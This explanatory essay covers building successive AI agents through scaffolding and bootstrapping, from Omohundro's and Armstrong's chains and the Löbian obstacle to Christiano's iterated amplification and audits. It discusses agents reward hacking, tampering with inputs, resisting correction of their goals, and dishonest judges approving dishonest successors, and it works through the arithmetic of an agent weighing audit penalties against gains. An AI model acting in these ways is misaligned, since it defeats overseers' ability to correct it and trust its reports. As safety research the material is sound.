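# Scaffolding as a way to build stronger AI agents from earlier ones

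## What a scaffold is and how an earlier agent can be reused

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions. For example, it might read a file, run a command and use the result to choose the next command. Most agents of the mid-2020s are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the network retains no memory between requests and cannot open a file. Engineers therefore surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, that supplies its instructions, stores its notes and carries out its commands.

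"Scaffolding" also has an older meaning in AI safety. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) proposed that people build a sequence of provably safe AI systems, each of which helps construct and verify a stronger and less restricted successor. He compared this to building a stone arch, which masons support with a wooden form until it can stand on its own. In this sense, the scaffold is an earlier AI system that helps people build a later one.

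The idea is appealing because people can examine a weak agent fairly well but may be unable to examine a much stronger one. If the weak agent's good behaviour passed reliably to its successors, people could do most of the examining at the start of the chain. Whether it does is now a practical question, because AI companies use their current models to make the next ones.

### Where the two meanings meet

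The software meaning is the common one today. BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI, defines scaffolding as methods for making a model more capable after training, usually excluding those that change the model's internals. In its explainer, BlueDot also extends the term to iterated amplification, a method that OpenAI proposed for training models on tasks too large for a person to check in one go. A person splits the task into pieces, separate copies of a model complete them, and the combined result becomes training data for the next model. The arrangement of copies is a scaffold in the software sense, while the training step also makes the current model a scaffold in Omohundro's sense.

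The meanings also overlap when one model writes the software in which another model runs. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which a strong model built scaffolds for a weaker one. The best run raised the weaker model's score by 0.423, to 0.912, without changing its weights. The builder's quality mattered more than the number of trial evaluations it was allowed. But these runs had a stronger model helping a weaker one, while a chain of successors needs weaker models to help build stronger ones. In the paper, the gains also shrank as the target model got stronger, because a strong target makes fewer errors to correct and a clumsy scaffold can spoil answers that were already right.

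Below, "scaffold" means the software, and "bootstrapping" means repeatedly using earlier agents to make later ones.

### Notation

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent at time t as a pair:

A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t))

Here θ stands for the base model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Σ stands for the scaffold, which some engineers call a "harness". Σ consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and the control logic includes any safety constraints that the software imposes from outside the model. The text of the task in progress is part of neither θ nor Σ. An agent can learn a good deal during a task and lose it all when the task ends, so a new agent version requires a lasting change to θ or Σ.

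*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent differently, into assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture (the harness, the workflow and any team of agents) and weights. It counts the agent as changed only when the agent keeps something from an experience and uses it in later work. Repairing a customer's program does not by itself meet this standard, because it changes only the program, and the paper classifies AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, the same way.

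A second formula describes the step from one version to the next. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write it as

A(t+1) = IMPROVE(A(0..t); S(t))

The first argument is the whole set of versions so far, because many systems keep an archive and can return to an earlier version when a recent one turns out badly. S(t) is the evidence used for the update, which can be task results, records of what the agent did, critiques, the outcomes of checks, or the code changes themselves.

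The formula does not specify which agent carries out IMPROVE. *RSI-Env* (2026), which sets up an environment for such experiments, distinguishes two arrangements. In the "Self" arrangement, each accepted successor produces the next update, so a fault in version 3 can shape version 4 and every later version. In the "Teacher" arrangement, a fixed outside agent makes every update. That agent's faults will recur, and their effects can still accumulate in the target, but the agent itself does not get worse. *RSI-Env* also tracks the code, records and half-finished work that persist between rounds. These can also carry a fault forward, even when an update changes neither the weights nor the scaffold.

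### Four uses of an earlier agent

An earlier agent can be a component that its successor calls while running. Automated checks in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 screen every request and send those on offensive hacking, and many on sensitive biology, to one of the company's Opus models. According to an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, flagged requests about developing frontier language models would also go to Opus 4.8, an earlier release. In the notation, the older model is part of the newer system's Σ. The older model's caution applies only to requests that reach it, so the protection depends on how well the checks route requests.

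An earlier agent can also build its successor. In ELITE, a method from Ren, Rong and colleagues, a coding agent reads its own source code, writes several separate modifications and merges the compatible ones into a single descendant, while the base model stays fixed. The descendant replaces its parent only if it passes an acceptance gate, which tests whether the program compiles, imports its parts and gets through a short trial of its main functions. The gate does not test whether the descendant still refuses what its parent refused.

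The earlier agent acts as a teacher when it supplies training data. In BlueDot's example, copies of the current model summarise the chapters of a novel, a person combines the chapter summaries, and the finished summary helps to train the next model. The person can check a few of the chapter summaries without announcing which, so the copies have a reason to be accurate in all of them.

Lastly, an earlier agent can judge candidates. SIFT, a system that Ren, Rong and colleagues discuss, has a language model compare proposed code changes and rank them, which saves much of the resources needed to test every one. Ranking changes is a weaker judgment than approving one, but an earlier agent could make the same kind of judgment to decide whether a successor goes into use.

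One agent often fills several of these roles. In ELITE, the same base model proposes the changes, writes them and decides which to keep. A judge that shares the builder's blind spots is unlikely to notice the mistakes those blind spots cause.

The roles also differ in how easily people can undo a mistake. Someone can read and revert a builder's edits to Σ, but a teacher's influence goes into θ, where it is spread over the whole network. In their surveys, Ren, Chen and colleagues call scaffold changes faster and more reversible, and Zhou and colleagues add that deeper changes affect more decisions and are harder to trace to a cause. A faulty teacher therefore seems more worrying than a faulty builder that edits only the scaffold. A builder that writes the training code for the next model can affect that model's θ too.

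### What it would mean to preserve safety

Five safety properties are at issue. The first is the agent's goals, meaning what it tries to bring about, including when nobody is watching. The second is refusal of harmful requests, such as those for working malware. The third is honesty about the world and about its own work, including its failures. The fourth is acceptance of correction, meaning that the agent lets people stop, retrain or replace it. The fifth is reasoning that people can inspect, meaning that the steps the agent writes down are the ones that actually lead to its decisions.

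These are much vaguer than the properties Omohundro had in mind. In his slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), he asks that a program run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down reliably. One can imagine a mathematical proof of each. Nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to prove a theorem about it, which is why most current work measures safety properties by testing.

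An update step preserves a property if the successor has the property whenever the parent does. This definition has at least three complications.

A safety property belongs to the pair (θ, Σ) of weights and scaffold, and may not survive a change in either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that one can infer an agent's behaviour from the answers of the bare model. This assumption requires behaviour to stay the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper argues that it may well not, but describes its case as preliminary and the question as open. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites two studies that offer some support. Yin and colleagues tested embodied agents on 750 tasks and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice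 of model did. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training based on human feedback did not prevent misaligned behaviour once a model moved from chat to agentic work. Changing the scaffold can also improve safety. Rosser and Foerster searched for scaffolds that would make a multi-agent system safer and reported a 79.4% improvement. A builder that changes only the scaffold can therefore remove or add a safety property.

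Greater ability also makes failed refusals more dangerous. A parent that cannot write a working exploit does little harm when it fails to refuse a request for one. Its successor may refuse just as often on the same test but do far more harm when it fails. An unchanged score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and developers have to update the test to cover the agent's new abilities.

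Finally, preservation says nothing about whether the property was any good. A process that copies goals perfectly will copy a mistaken goal perfectly.

### The argument by induction

The safety case for bootstrapping has the form of a mathematical induction. Let P be the property that people want every version to have.

- Base case: A(0) has P.
- Step: if every version from A(0) to A(t) has P, then IMPROVE produces an A(t+1) that has P.
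- Conclusion: every version has P, however long the chain.

The step has to assume that P holds for all earlier versions, not only the latest, because IMPROVE may draw on any of them. If the step holds, people need to examine only one weak agent and one general rule, and never have to directly judge an agent they cannot understand.

Most of the difficulty is in the step. An agent that refuses every harmful request may still write faulty training code, so P has to include the ability to make successors that have P, which is a much stronger demand than ordinary good conduct. There is also a gap in the evidence S(t), because the assumption covers the agents but not their tests. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, points out that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to solve a training environment, even one that its designers made with great care. A record of such successes would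 teach a successor to cheat, even though no earlier agent meant it to.

Suppose, then, that the step is only nearly right. The following is a toy model, with invented numbers. Let L(t) be the level of some safety property in version t, starting at 100%, and let each generation lose a fraction ε of whatever level remains:

L(t+1) = (1 − ε) × L(t), so L(t) = (1 − ε)^t

With ε = 0.01, the level after 50 generations is 0.99^50, or about 60%, and it falls below half after 69. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same point with a technique that is 99.9% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 95.12% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500.

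That version of the model has no repair in it. In practice people retrain models, fix faults and return to older versions. Let each step also restore a fraction r of what the parent was missing:

L(t+1) = L(t) − ε × L(t) + r × (1 − L(t))

The level stops moving when loss and repair are equal, that is, when ε × L = r × (1 − L). This gives

L = r / (r + ε)

For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.04, the level settles at 80% and is down to about 82% by generation 50. A modest amount of repair therefore turns an endless decline into a plateau, but a high plateau takes much more repair. Settling at 99% with the same ε would require r = 0.99. This is because the equation above leaves each new loss uncorrected for a generation. If the repair happens before the successor goes into use, it also works on the new losses, and an r of about one half is enough for 99%.

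The model assumes that ε and r are constant and that losses are independent, and neither assumption is likely to be true. If every generation learns from data with the same gap, the same part of the property is lost each time, so there is little further loss after the first. But a judge that has become slightly dishonest may approve a more dishonest successor, in which case each loss makes further losses more likely and the decline is faster than the formula gives. ε could also rise as agents become too capable for the people and systems that supervise them, or fall if later agents are better at safety work.

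The 60% could be the share of situations in which the fiftieth agent still behaves as it should. Or each step could carry a 1% chance of losing the property altogether. In that case, 60% is the chance that a given chain still has the property, and r is the chance per generation that people restore it after a loss. The equations are the same, but this all-or-nothing reading seems to fit acceptance of correction better. For that property, r is unlikely to stay at 0.04, because an agent that has stopped accepting correction will resist the repair. With r near zero, the level no longer plateaus and again falls as 0.99^t.

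## Chains of provably safe agents, 1965 to 2015

The idea of machines that design better machines is older than any method for keeping them safe. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He favoured it, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

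Good added one proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This covers only the first machine, which is the base case in an argument by induction. Each machine uses its ability to design the next, so there is some reason to expect ability to carry over. Good's argument includes no such reason for docility. Several later proposals were attempts to supply one, mostly through mathematical proof.

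### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave an exact rule for a program that can rewrite all of its own code. The program has two parts. One deals with the environment and may be quite poor at first. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment as far as the designers know it, and a utility function. The utility function is a formula that scores outcomes, typically by the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The program carries out a rewrite only after it has proved that

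expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of keeping the code and searching on

"Searching on" includes every better rewrite that the search might find later, so a rewrite that passes is also better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and he uses it to answer people who ask what prevents a later rewrite from doing damage. The first rewrite affects all later ones, so its proof must already account for their effects. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is worthwhile according to the old one.

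If this worked, it would provide the inductive step that bootstrapping needs, at least for whatever the utility function expresses. The guarantee depends on the axioms being consistent, and it is useful in practice only if they are also true of the machine and its surroundings.

The design has remained impractical, partly because the search is so slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among programs that generate proofs, and a program's share falls exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that finds the needed proof is 30 instructions long, its share is 10^-30, and the search could take about 10^30 times as long as running that program alone. The paper's guarantee of optimal speed ignores constant factors like this one. The machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher is better and switch to it, but the slow initial searcher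 would have to find that proof.

Better theorem provers would help with the search, but someone would still have to write axioms about the environment that are strong enough to prove something useful. Schmidhuber allows these axioms to be probabilistic and ends by asking which theorems designers should add at the start to make a practical machine.

The Gödel machine must also ignore some improvements because their benefit cannot be proved. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the benefit of a rewrite may be one of them. Schmidhuber replies that human designers could not prove the benefit either. This is true, but engineers often adopt a change because it does well in tests. Later coding agents that borrow the name, such as the one in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also rely on test results.

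### Armstrong's chain

Stuart Armstrong wanted to replace proof with trust. He presented the idea in a seminar at Oxford while he was a researcher at the company InhibOx. According to the seminar abstract, he aimed to reduce the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". He described the method in his 2007 paper, *Chaining God*.

The chain starts with an AI that humans can understand and verify. This AI improves a copy of itself and checks whether the copy is trustworthy, and the copy then does the same with a further copy. The AI at the top may be far beyond human understanding, but a series of lesser AIs connects it to people, and each can judge the one above it. When Armstrong (2008) introduced *Chaining God* to an online discussion list, he also described how the top AI would work out what follows from a given moral system and humans would decide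 whether they would accept the result. He thought people were clueless at predicting such consequences but skilled at judging them.

A summary on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, lists the drawbacks that Armstrong acknowledged. The chain learns only from present human values, so he thought it unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future. Each AI may improve its successor only as far as it can still understand the result. Supervision at every link takes time, and whenever the developers start over, they have to go back to an AI that humans can understand. A competitor who skipped the checks would presumably get ahead.

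Armstrong called the procedure "political and imperfect". The outcome depends on what decisions people make along the way and how they make them. The procedure is meant to reach a suitably great and non-lethal future, not to find the ideal one. One section of the paper lists ways the procedure could be wrong, and Armstrong asked readers to suggest more.

He also called the procedure robust, but this claim is harder to accept because the people at the bottom learn about the top AI through every link in between. Errors of judgment therefore compound, like the losses in the earlier toy model, and one dishonest link could mislead people about every AI above it. The chain needs a way to make each judgment very reliable.

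### Omohundro's scaffolding

Omohundro's answer was to use proof at every link. In his comparison with the stone arch, the early AI systems are the wooden form. They model human values and forms of government, and they construct proofs that more complex and less limited successors are safe. An advantage over Armstrong's chain is that people need not trust the AI that found a proof, because a simple program can check the proof quickly, even though finding it can be very hard. People still have to trust the checker and the axioms, and be sure that the theorem means what they intended.

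*Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) gives some of these theorems for the early systems. A system must run only on specified hardware, stay within its allocated resources, and not replicate on its own or improve itself in uncontrolled ways. Engineers already had more than a hundred tools for formal verification and had used them on hardware, compilers and operating systems. Omohundro thought proof seemed to be the only path open. He wrote that an AI that had learned morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but he could not see how people would become sure enough to deploy it.

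For more advanced systems, which act directly in the world, he called the specification more challenging and left his approaches for "a later time". This leaves a gap in the strategy. The early systems are safe because they stay within their limits, which does not show that their model of human values is correct. If a successor's safety theorem refers to that model, the successor can pursue the wrong thing even if the proof is flawless. The 2013 proposal also does not specify how much less limited each successor may be, or how people would know when to remove the limits, whereas a mason can use mechanics to work out whether a finished arch will stand without its wooden form.

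### The Löbian obstacle

Even with a satisfactory definition of safety, a logical difficulty would remain, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves successors similar to itself, so the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trusting a successor means being able to prove that any conclusion it reaches will be true.

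Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of inference) strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ. Arithmetic can encode proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about its own proofs. □φ denotes the statement, expressed in T, that T proves φ.

One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem says that it can do so only where this is no help:

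if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

If T proves that φ is true whenever φ is provable in T, then T proves φ. The argument uses a self-referential sentence.

1. Assume T ⊢ (□φ → φ). By a construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify the proof of ψ. So it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
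3. Together with the assumption, this gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. But □ψ → φ is what ψ says, so T proves ψ.
5. T therefore proves □ψ, and by line 3 it proves φ.

If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that every statement it proves is true.

To see how this affects an agent, take an agent A that controls the sluice of a dam. Its goal G is that the reservoir does not overflow. A takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to hand over to a successor B, which follows the same rule, also in T, but searches for proofs much faster. If B finds no proof, it calls an engineer, and A can prove that this is safe. Let b be the action of opening the sluice halfway. A reasons as follows:

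1. If B takes b, then B has found a proof in T that b leads to G. In symbols, b → □(b → G).
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G. In symbols, □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. So if B takes b, the reservoir does not overflow.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T also proves b → G. The proof of the theorem also shows how to turn a proof of line 2 into a proof of b → G. So A must itself prove that opening the sluice halfway is safe before it can trust B to do so. A might manage this for one action, but then it gains nothing from B's greater speed.

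A blanket approval would need line 2 for every action B might take, including jamming the sluice shut. T would then prove that jamming the sluice prevents an overflow, and since B needs only a proof to act, it would be free to jam it. This problem arises even if B is neither malicious nor badly built, and A cannot approve even an exact copy of itself this way.

A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory. Such theories can be arranged in a ladder that starts with a theory T0. T1 adds to T0 every statement of the form "if T0 proves φ, then φ", T2 does the same for T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T3 can prove line 2 for a successor that reasons in T2, because T3 includes that statement as an axiom. The successor can approve one that reasons in T1, which can approve one in T0, where the ladder ends. A chain of 50 successors needs a first agent that reasons in T50, so the designers have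 to decide the chain's maximum length in advance. Each successor must also accept fewer mathematical assumptions than its parent, an odd restriction on agents that are supposed to be more capable. Extending the ladder to infinity does not help, because an agent at the first infinite level trusts all the finite levels but must pick one of them for its successor, and only finitely many levels lie below that one.

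### Partial remedies

The simplest way around the obstacle is for A's designers to let it create any successor that acts only on proofs in T and passes the same restriction on. The chain could then continue indefinitely, and if T is sound, its actions would be safe. But no agent in the chain could prove that the rule was good, so none could use its own reasoning to judge a proposed change to it. The agents would also have to use T forever. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling agents, makes a similar case for assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes very capable. The commenter thinks that the Löbian obstacle matters for full self-improvement up to superintelligence, but that a fixed level might make it easier to argue for the safety of less ambitious systems.

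Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a remedy called parametric polymorphism. All the agents use one theory, which contains a number κ of unspecified value. Roughly, when a successor proves something about κ, its parent may accept the same statement about κ − 1. Trust still decreases at each step, but no agent knows how much is left, so each can use the same theory as its parent. Some readers took this to mean that the chain was still finite. In *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter replied that it was not, because such an agent never discovers the value of κ and can always approve another. The remedy reduces proof strength, however, and an attempt in the same discussion to extend it to infinite values turned out to be wrong.

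Other constructions keep their proof strength but run into what these researchers call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and may take any action that it can prove will lead to the button being pressed. Today it considers leaving the job to tomorrow's version. Tomorrow's version will also act only on a proof that the button will eventually be pressed, and today's version trusts such proofs, so it concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. An agent needs some trust in its own theory to approve a copy of itself, but too much can let it put off its task forever.

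All this work assumes agents that act only on proofs. The main results also assume an environment that follows fixed rules, although Yudkowsky and Herreshoff allow parts of it to be unknown. They call their extension to probabilities and expected utility very crude, and leave open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it is uncertain. Researchers have since tried several approaches, but none has become an accepted general solution. One set of informal research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent that is slightly wrong about which action its future self will choose. The error does not grow when the agent evaluates a self-modification, so the agent may prefer a bad modification by at most that amount. This is encouraging for a single decision, but according to the notes, the error remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards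 zero as the agent learns.

### Trusting a successor that one cannot simulate

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain why A cannot avoid the problem by simulating B. If an agent could predict every action of its successor, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. So it must reason about the successor in general terms, for example from the rule by which the successor chooses. They call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Similarly, someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's next move but can be fairly sure who will win.

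According to Fallenstein and Soares, the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect this limit because it scores each option by working through everything that could follow, including whatever a successor would do in each case. They preferred the proof-based models because in these an agent can reason about a rule without knowing which actions it will produce. They did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but presented these models as the best formal picture then available. Four years later the institute's researchers still treated the problem as open. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the obstacles for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent must use models that fit inside the environment they describe, and must reason about itself as one more physical system. Work published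 in 2026 on the limits of computability and statistics raises related doubts about checking successors from outside.

It is unclear how much of this applies to present-day agents. An AI company that tests a successor does not claim to have proved anything about it, so Löb's theorem does not stop the company from approving it. The theorem rules out only a general proof by an agent that all successors reasoning as it does will be right. Omohundro's chain would have needed such a proof once its systems could prove as much as the systems checking them.

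### When an ideal agent keeps its goals

A separate question is whether an agent that could rewrite its goals would choose to. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would normally protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future versions share them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true.

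In the paper's model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. The agent scores a future by adding up the utility of each step, discounting later steps by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The paper compares three ways of computing this score.

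A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges future steps by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions even after it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that it will act differently after modifying itself.

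Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. To put invented numbers on this, let γ = 0.9, so that a steady utility of x per step adds up to 10x. If the agent leaves its goal alone, it plays well and averages 0.6. If it changes its goal, it stops caring about chess, and its play is worth only 0.1 by the original function. Counting from the step after the choice, the scores are:

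| Agent | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keeps it |

The paper proves the general version of each row. A hedonistic agent achieves the highest possible score, 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10, by switching to the constant function. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function.

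The proof of this last result is an induction over time. If the current policy is optimal by the original function, the agent will not choose a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the flaw would lower the expected score of choosing that successor. In this idealised setting, each step preserves optimality without loss, but only in situations that the agent can reach.

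The theorem holds because the agent knows the effect of every modification and evaluates every future exactly, including all the actions of its successors, which Fallenstein and Soares said a real agent cannot do. It therefore never has to trust a proof it has not found. The theorem also does not cover an agent that leaves its goal alone and tampers with its inputs, for example by altering the chess program to report wins.

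Even where the theorem applies, its conclusion has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix it. If they intended the agent to keep learning what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning, because a future change of values scores badly by its present ones. A chain of agents that perfectly preserves its original goals may therefore stop accepting correction.

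A later paper, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021) by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, considers four ways an agent can fall short of ideal. If the agent has slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of the environment or a wrong discount factor, the resulting misalignment does not increase over time. But its performance can deteriorate exponentially if it sometimes fails to choose the best action, because one of these mistakes can be a bad self-modification that makes further mistakes more likely. This last case seems the most relevant to a chain of successors, since any real agent will sometimes choose badly.

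## Weaker agents overseeing stronger ones, from 2014 onwards

The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed replacing proof with supervision. An overseer rates what a new agent does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This approach doesn't require a theorem about the agent, but the overseer has to tell good actions from bad ones even when the agent is more capable than the overseer. Much of Christiano's work on the problem between 2014 and 2018 was about how an overseer could do that.

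Christiano also wanted to preserve a looser property than the ones Omohundro hoped to prove. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he defined this property, "intent alignment", as an AI trying to do what its user wants. An intent-aligned agent can still misunderstand what its user wants or fail at the task.

### A weak overseer with more time

In December 2014 Christiano described an agent, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. It has no other goal. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains why this design is attractive. Human values are hard to learn in detail, but an agent with only a vague understanding of people can guess that they would disapprove of being killed or manipulated.

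Arthur's actions can be no better than Hugh's judgment of them, so the scheme needs a clever overseer. Christiano suggested giving a weak overseer more time to think. A moderately good chess player can often find the flaw in a better player's quick move by studying the position for an hour. A weak agent that thinks for long enough may likewise be able to judge an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then judge a slightly smarter one in the same way. The process stops when the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits the result.

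In practice, Hugh gets the extra thinking by asking Arthur for help with the ratings. Hugh oversees that help too, and may consult Arthur again while doing so. In principle this could continue forever, but Hugh needs to rate only a random sample of actions, and a model trained on those ratings predicts the rest. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but as it learns, the two judge better together, so Arthur's later training comes from a better overseer.

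In Armstrong's chain, each AI also judged the next, and Armstrong made this feasible by limiting each successor to what its predecessor could understand. Christiano instead strengthened the overseer by giving a person many copies of the old agent and plenty of time. One copy of the old agent may be weaker than one copy of the new agent, but if the scheme works, the person and the copies together are always stronger than the agent they judge.

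### ALBA and iterated amplification

Christiano turned the idea into an explicit algorithm, ALBA, in 2016. In slides from the following January, Christiano (2017) presented it as a way to bootstrap reward functions for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. He wanted an aligned version of whatever AI techniques turned out to work, because without one, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment and unaligned AI would gain influence.

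ALBA takes a person H and a number of rounds n, and returns an agent that should be aligned with H but much smarter. First, H trains a weak agent through demonstrations and rewards. Many copies of this agent then work together as a more powerful but slower system, which supplies the demonstrations and rewards for the next agent. These two steps repeat until round n. Christiano published a program with this structure, but it used placeholders for the learning algorithms and would not work until someone replaced them with real, powerful ones.

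The later and better-known version is iterated amplification and distillation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the framework, condenses it into one line:

A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n)))

A person takes part in every round. The steps have these inputs and outputs:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The overseer's own answers to easy questions | A(0), a fast agent that gives similar answers |
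| Amplify | A harder question, the overseer and several copies of A(n) | A better answer, produced slowly |
| Distil | Many questions, with the team's answers and ratings | A(n+1), a single fast agent |
| Audit | A random sample of A(n+1)'s actions and its explanations of them | Rewards and penalties that correct A(n+1) |

Suppose that the overseer consults ten copies of the agent in each round. In round 1, ten copies of A(0) each do part of the work, and A(1) learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In round 2, the overseer consults ten copies of A(1), each of which stands in for ten copies of A(0), making the equivalent of 100 copies of A(0). By round 6, the equivalent is 10^6 copies. Without distillation, the same work would take a million runs of A(0), plus 1 + 10 + … + 10^5 = 111,111 sessions in which an overseer divides up a question and combines the answers. With distillation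 at every round, producing the combined answer in round 6 takes one such session and ten runs of A(5). If every distilled agent needs the same amount of compute to run, A(6) can then answer using the compute of one run.

This assumes that distillation loses nothing, which is unrealistic. If each distilled agent captures only half of what its team could do, the total after six rounds is still 10 × 5^5 = 31,250 first-round agents. Zhu describes the procedure as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. This loss helps oversight because it leaves A(n+1) stronger than A(n) but much weaker than the team that trained it.

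A loss of ability in one round is harmless if the next round multiplies ability by ten, but ten copies of a slightly dishonest agent are no more honest than one. The scheme therefore relies on audits to protect the agent's aims, and according to Zhu, people commonly overlook this part. Imitation gets the new agent started, but most of the assurance is meant to come from a team that questions the agent about its reasons for acting, to any level of detail, and penalises it for subversive ones.

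These audits use a lot of resources, so the team does them rarely and makes the penalty severe. Zhu compares this to tax inspection. As an invented example, suppose the team audits 1% of actions and catches 90% of the bad ones it audits, or 0.9% of all bad actions. An agent that weighs gains against penalties will then avoid a bad action only if the penalty is more than about 110 times the gain. If the team catches just 10% of the bad actions it audits, the factor rises to 999, and if it catches none, no penalty is large enough. The comparison with tax inspection assumes that the agent already anticipates penalties. In training, a penalty mostly changes the weights in response to the cases the team catches, so the quality of the audit matters even more. Christiano was then concentrating on how to extract a comprehensible and truthful account of an agent's thinking, which was an unsolved part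 of the agenda.

### What Go supplies

The scheme had a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned without any human games. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a tree search explores what could follow from them. The search is a form of amplification because it picks better moves than the network does alone. Training then teaches the network to suggest the moves that the search picked, which is distillation. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats until the network plays very well even without much searching.

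Iterated amplification closely resembles expert iteration, a method that others had used for the board game Hex, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The main difference they identify is that iterated amplification has no external objective. The rules of Go determine who has won, so each round of training has a standard that does not depend on the current player's judgment. Nobody has a comparable rule for good economic policy. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way the person divides the question and combines the answers to its parts.

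The amplifier in Go is also a fixed algorithm, tree search, and people understand why looking further ahead improves on a first guess. Delegating to assistants is less predictable, because whether ten assistants improve the answer depends on the question and on how well the person divides it. The Go programs therefore show that amplification and distillation can raise ability a long way when there is a reliable score, but they are weak evidence about tasks without one.

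### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the training would work without correct answers to learn from. It could have failed because the agent learns from a team of copies of itself. The copies answer at random at the start, and the agent's target changes whenever it improves.

The implementation ran four processes in parallel. In the first, the overseer H answered sampled questions by asking the current agent X a series of subquestions, and the program recorded each of H's decisions. In the second, another model, H′, learned to predict those decisions. In the third, H′ took H's place and worked with copies of X to produce a much larger set of answered questions. In the fourth, X learned from these answers. Using H′ saves the overseer's time, because H′ only has to learn how to break up questions and combine answers.

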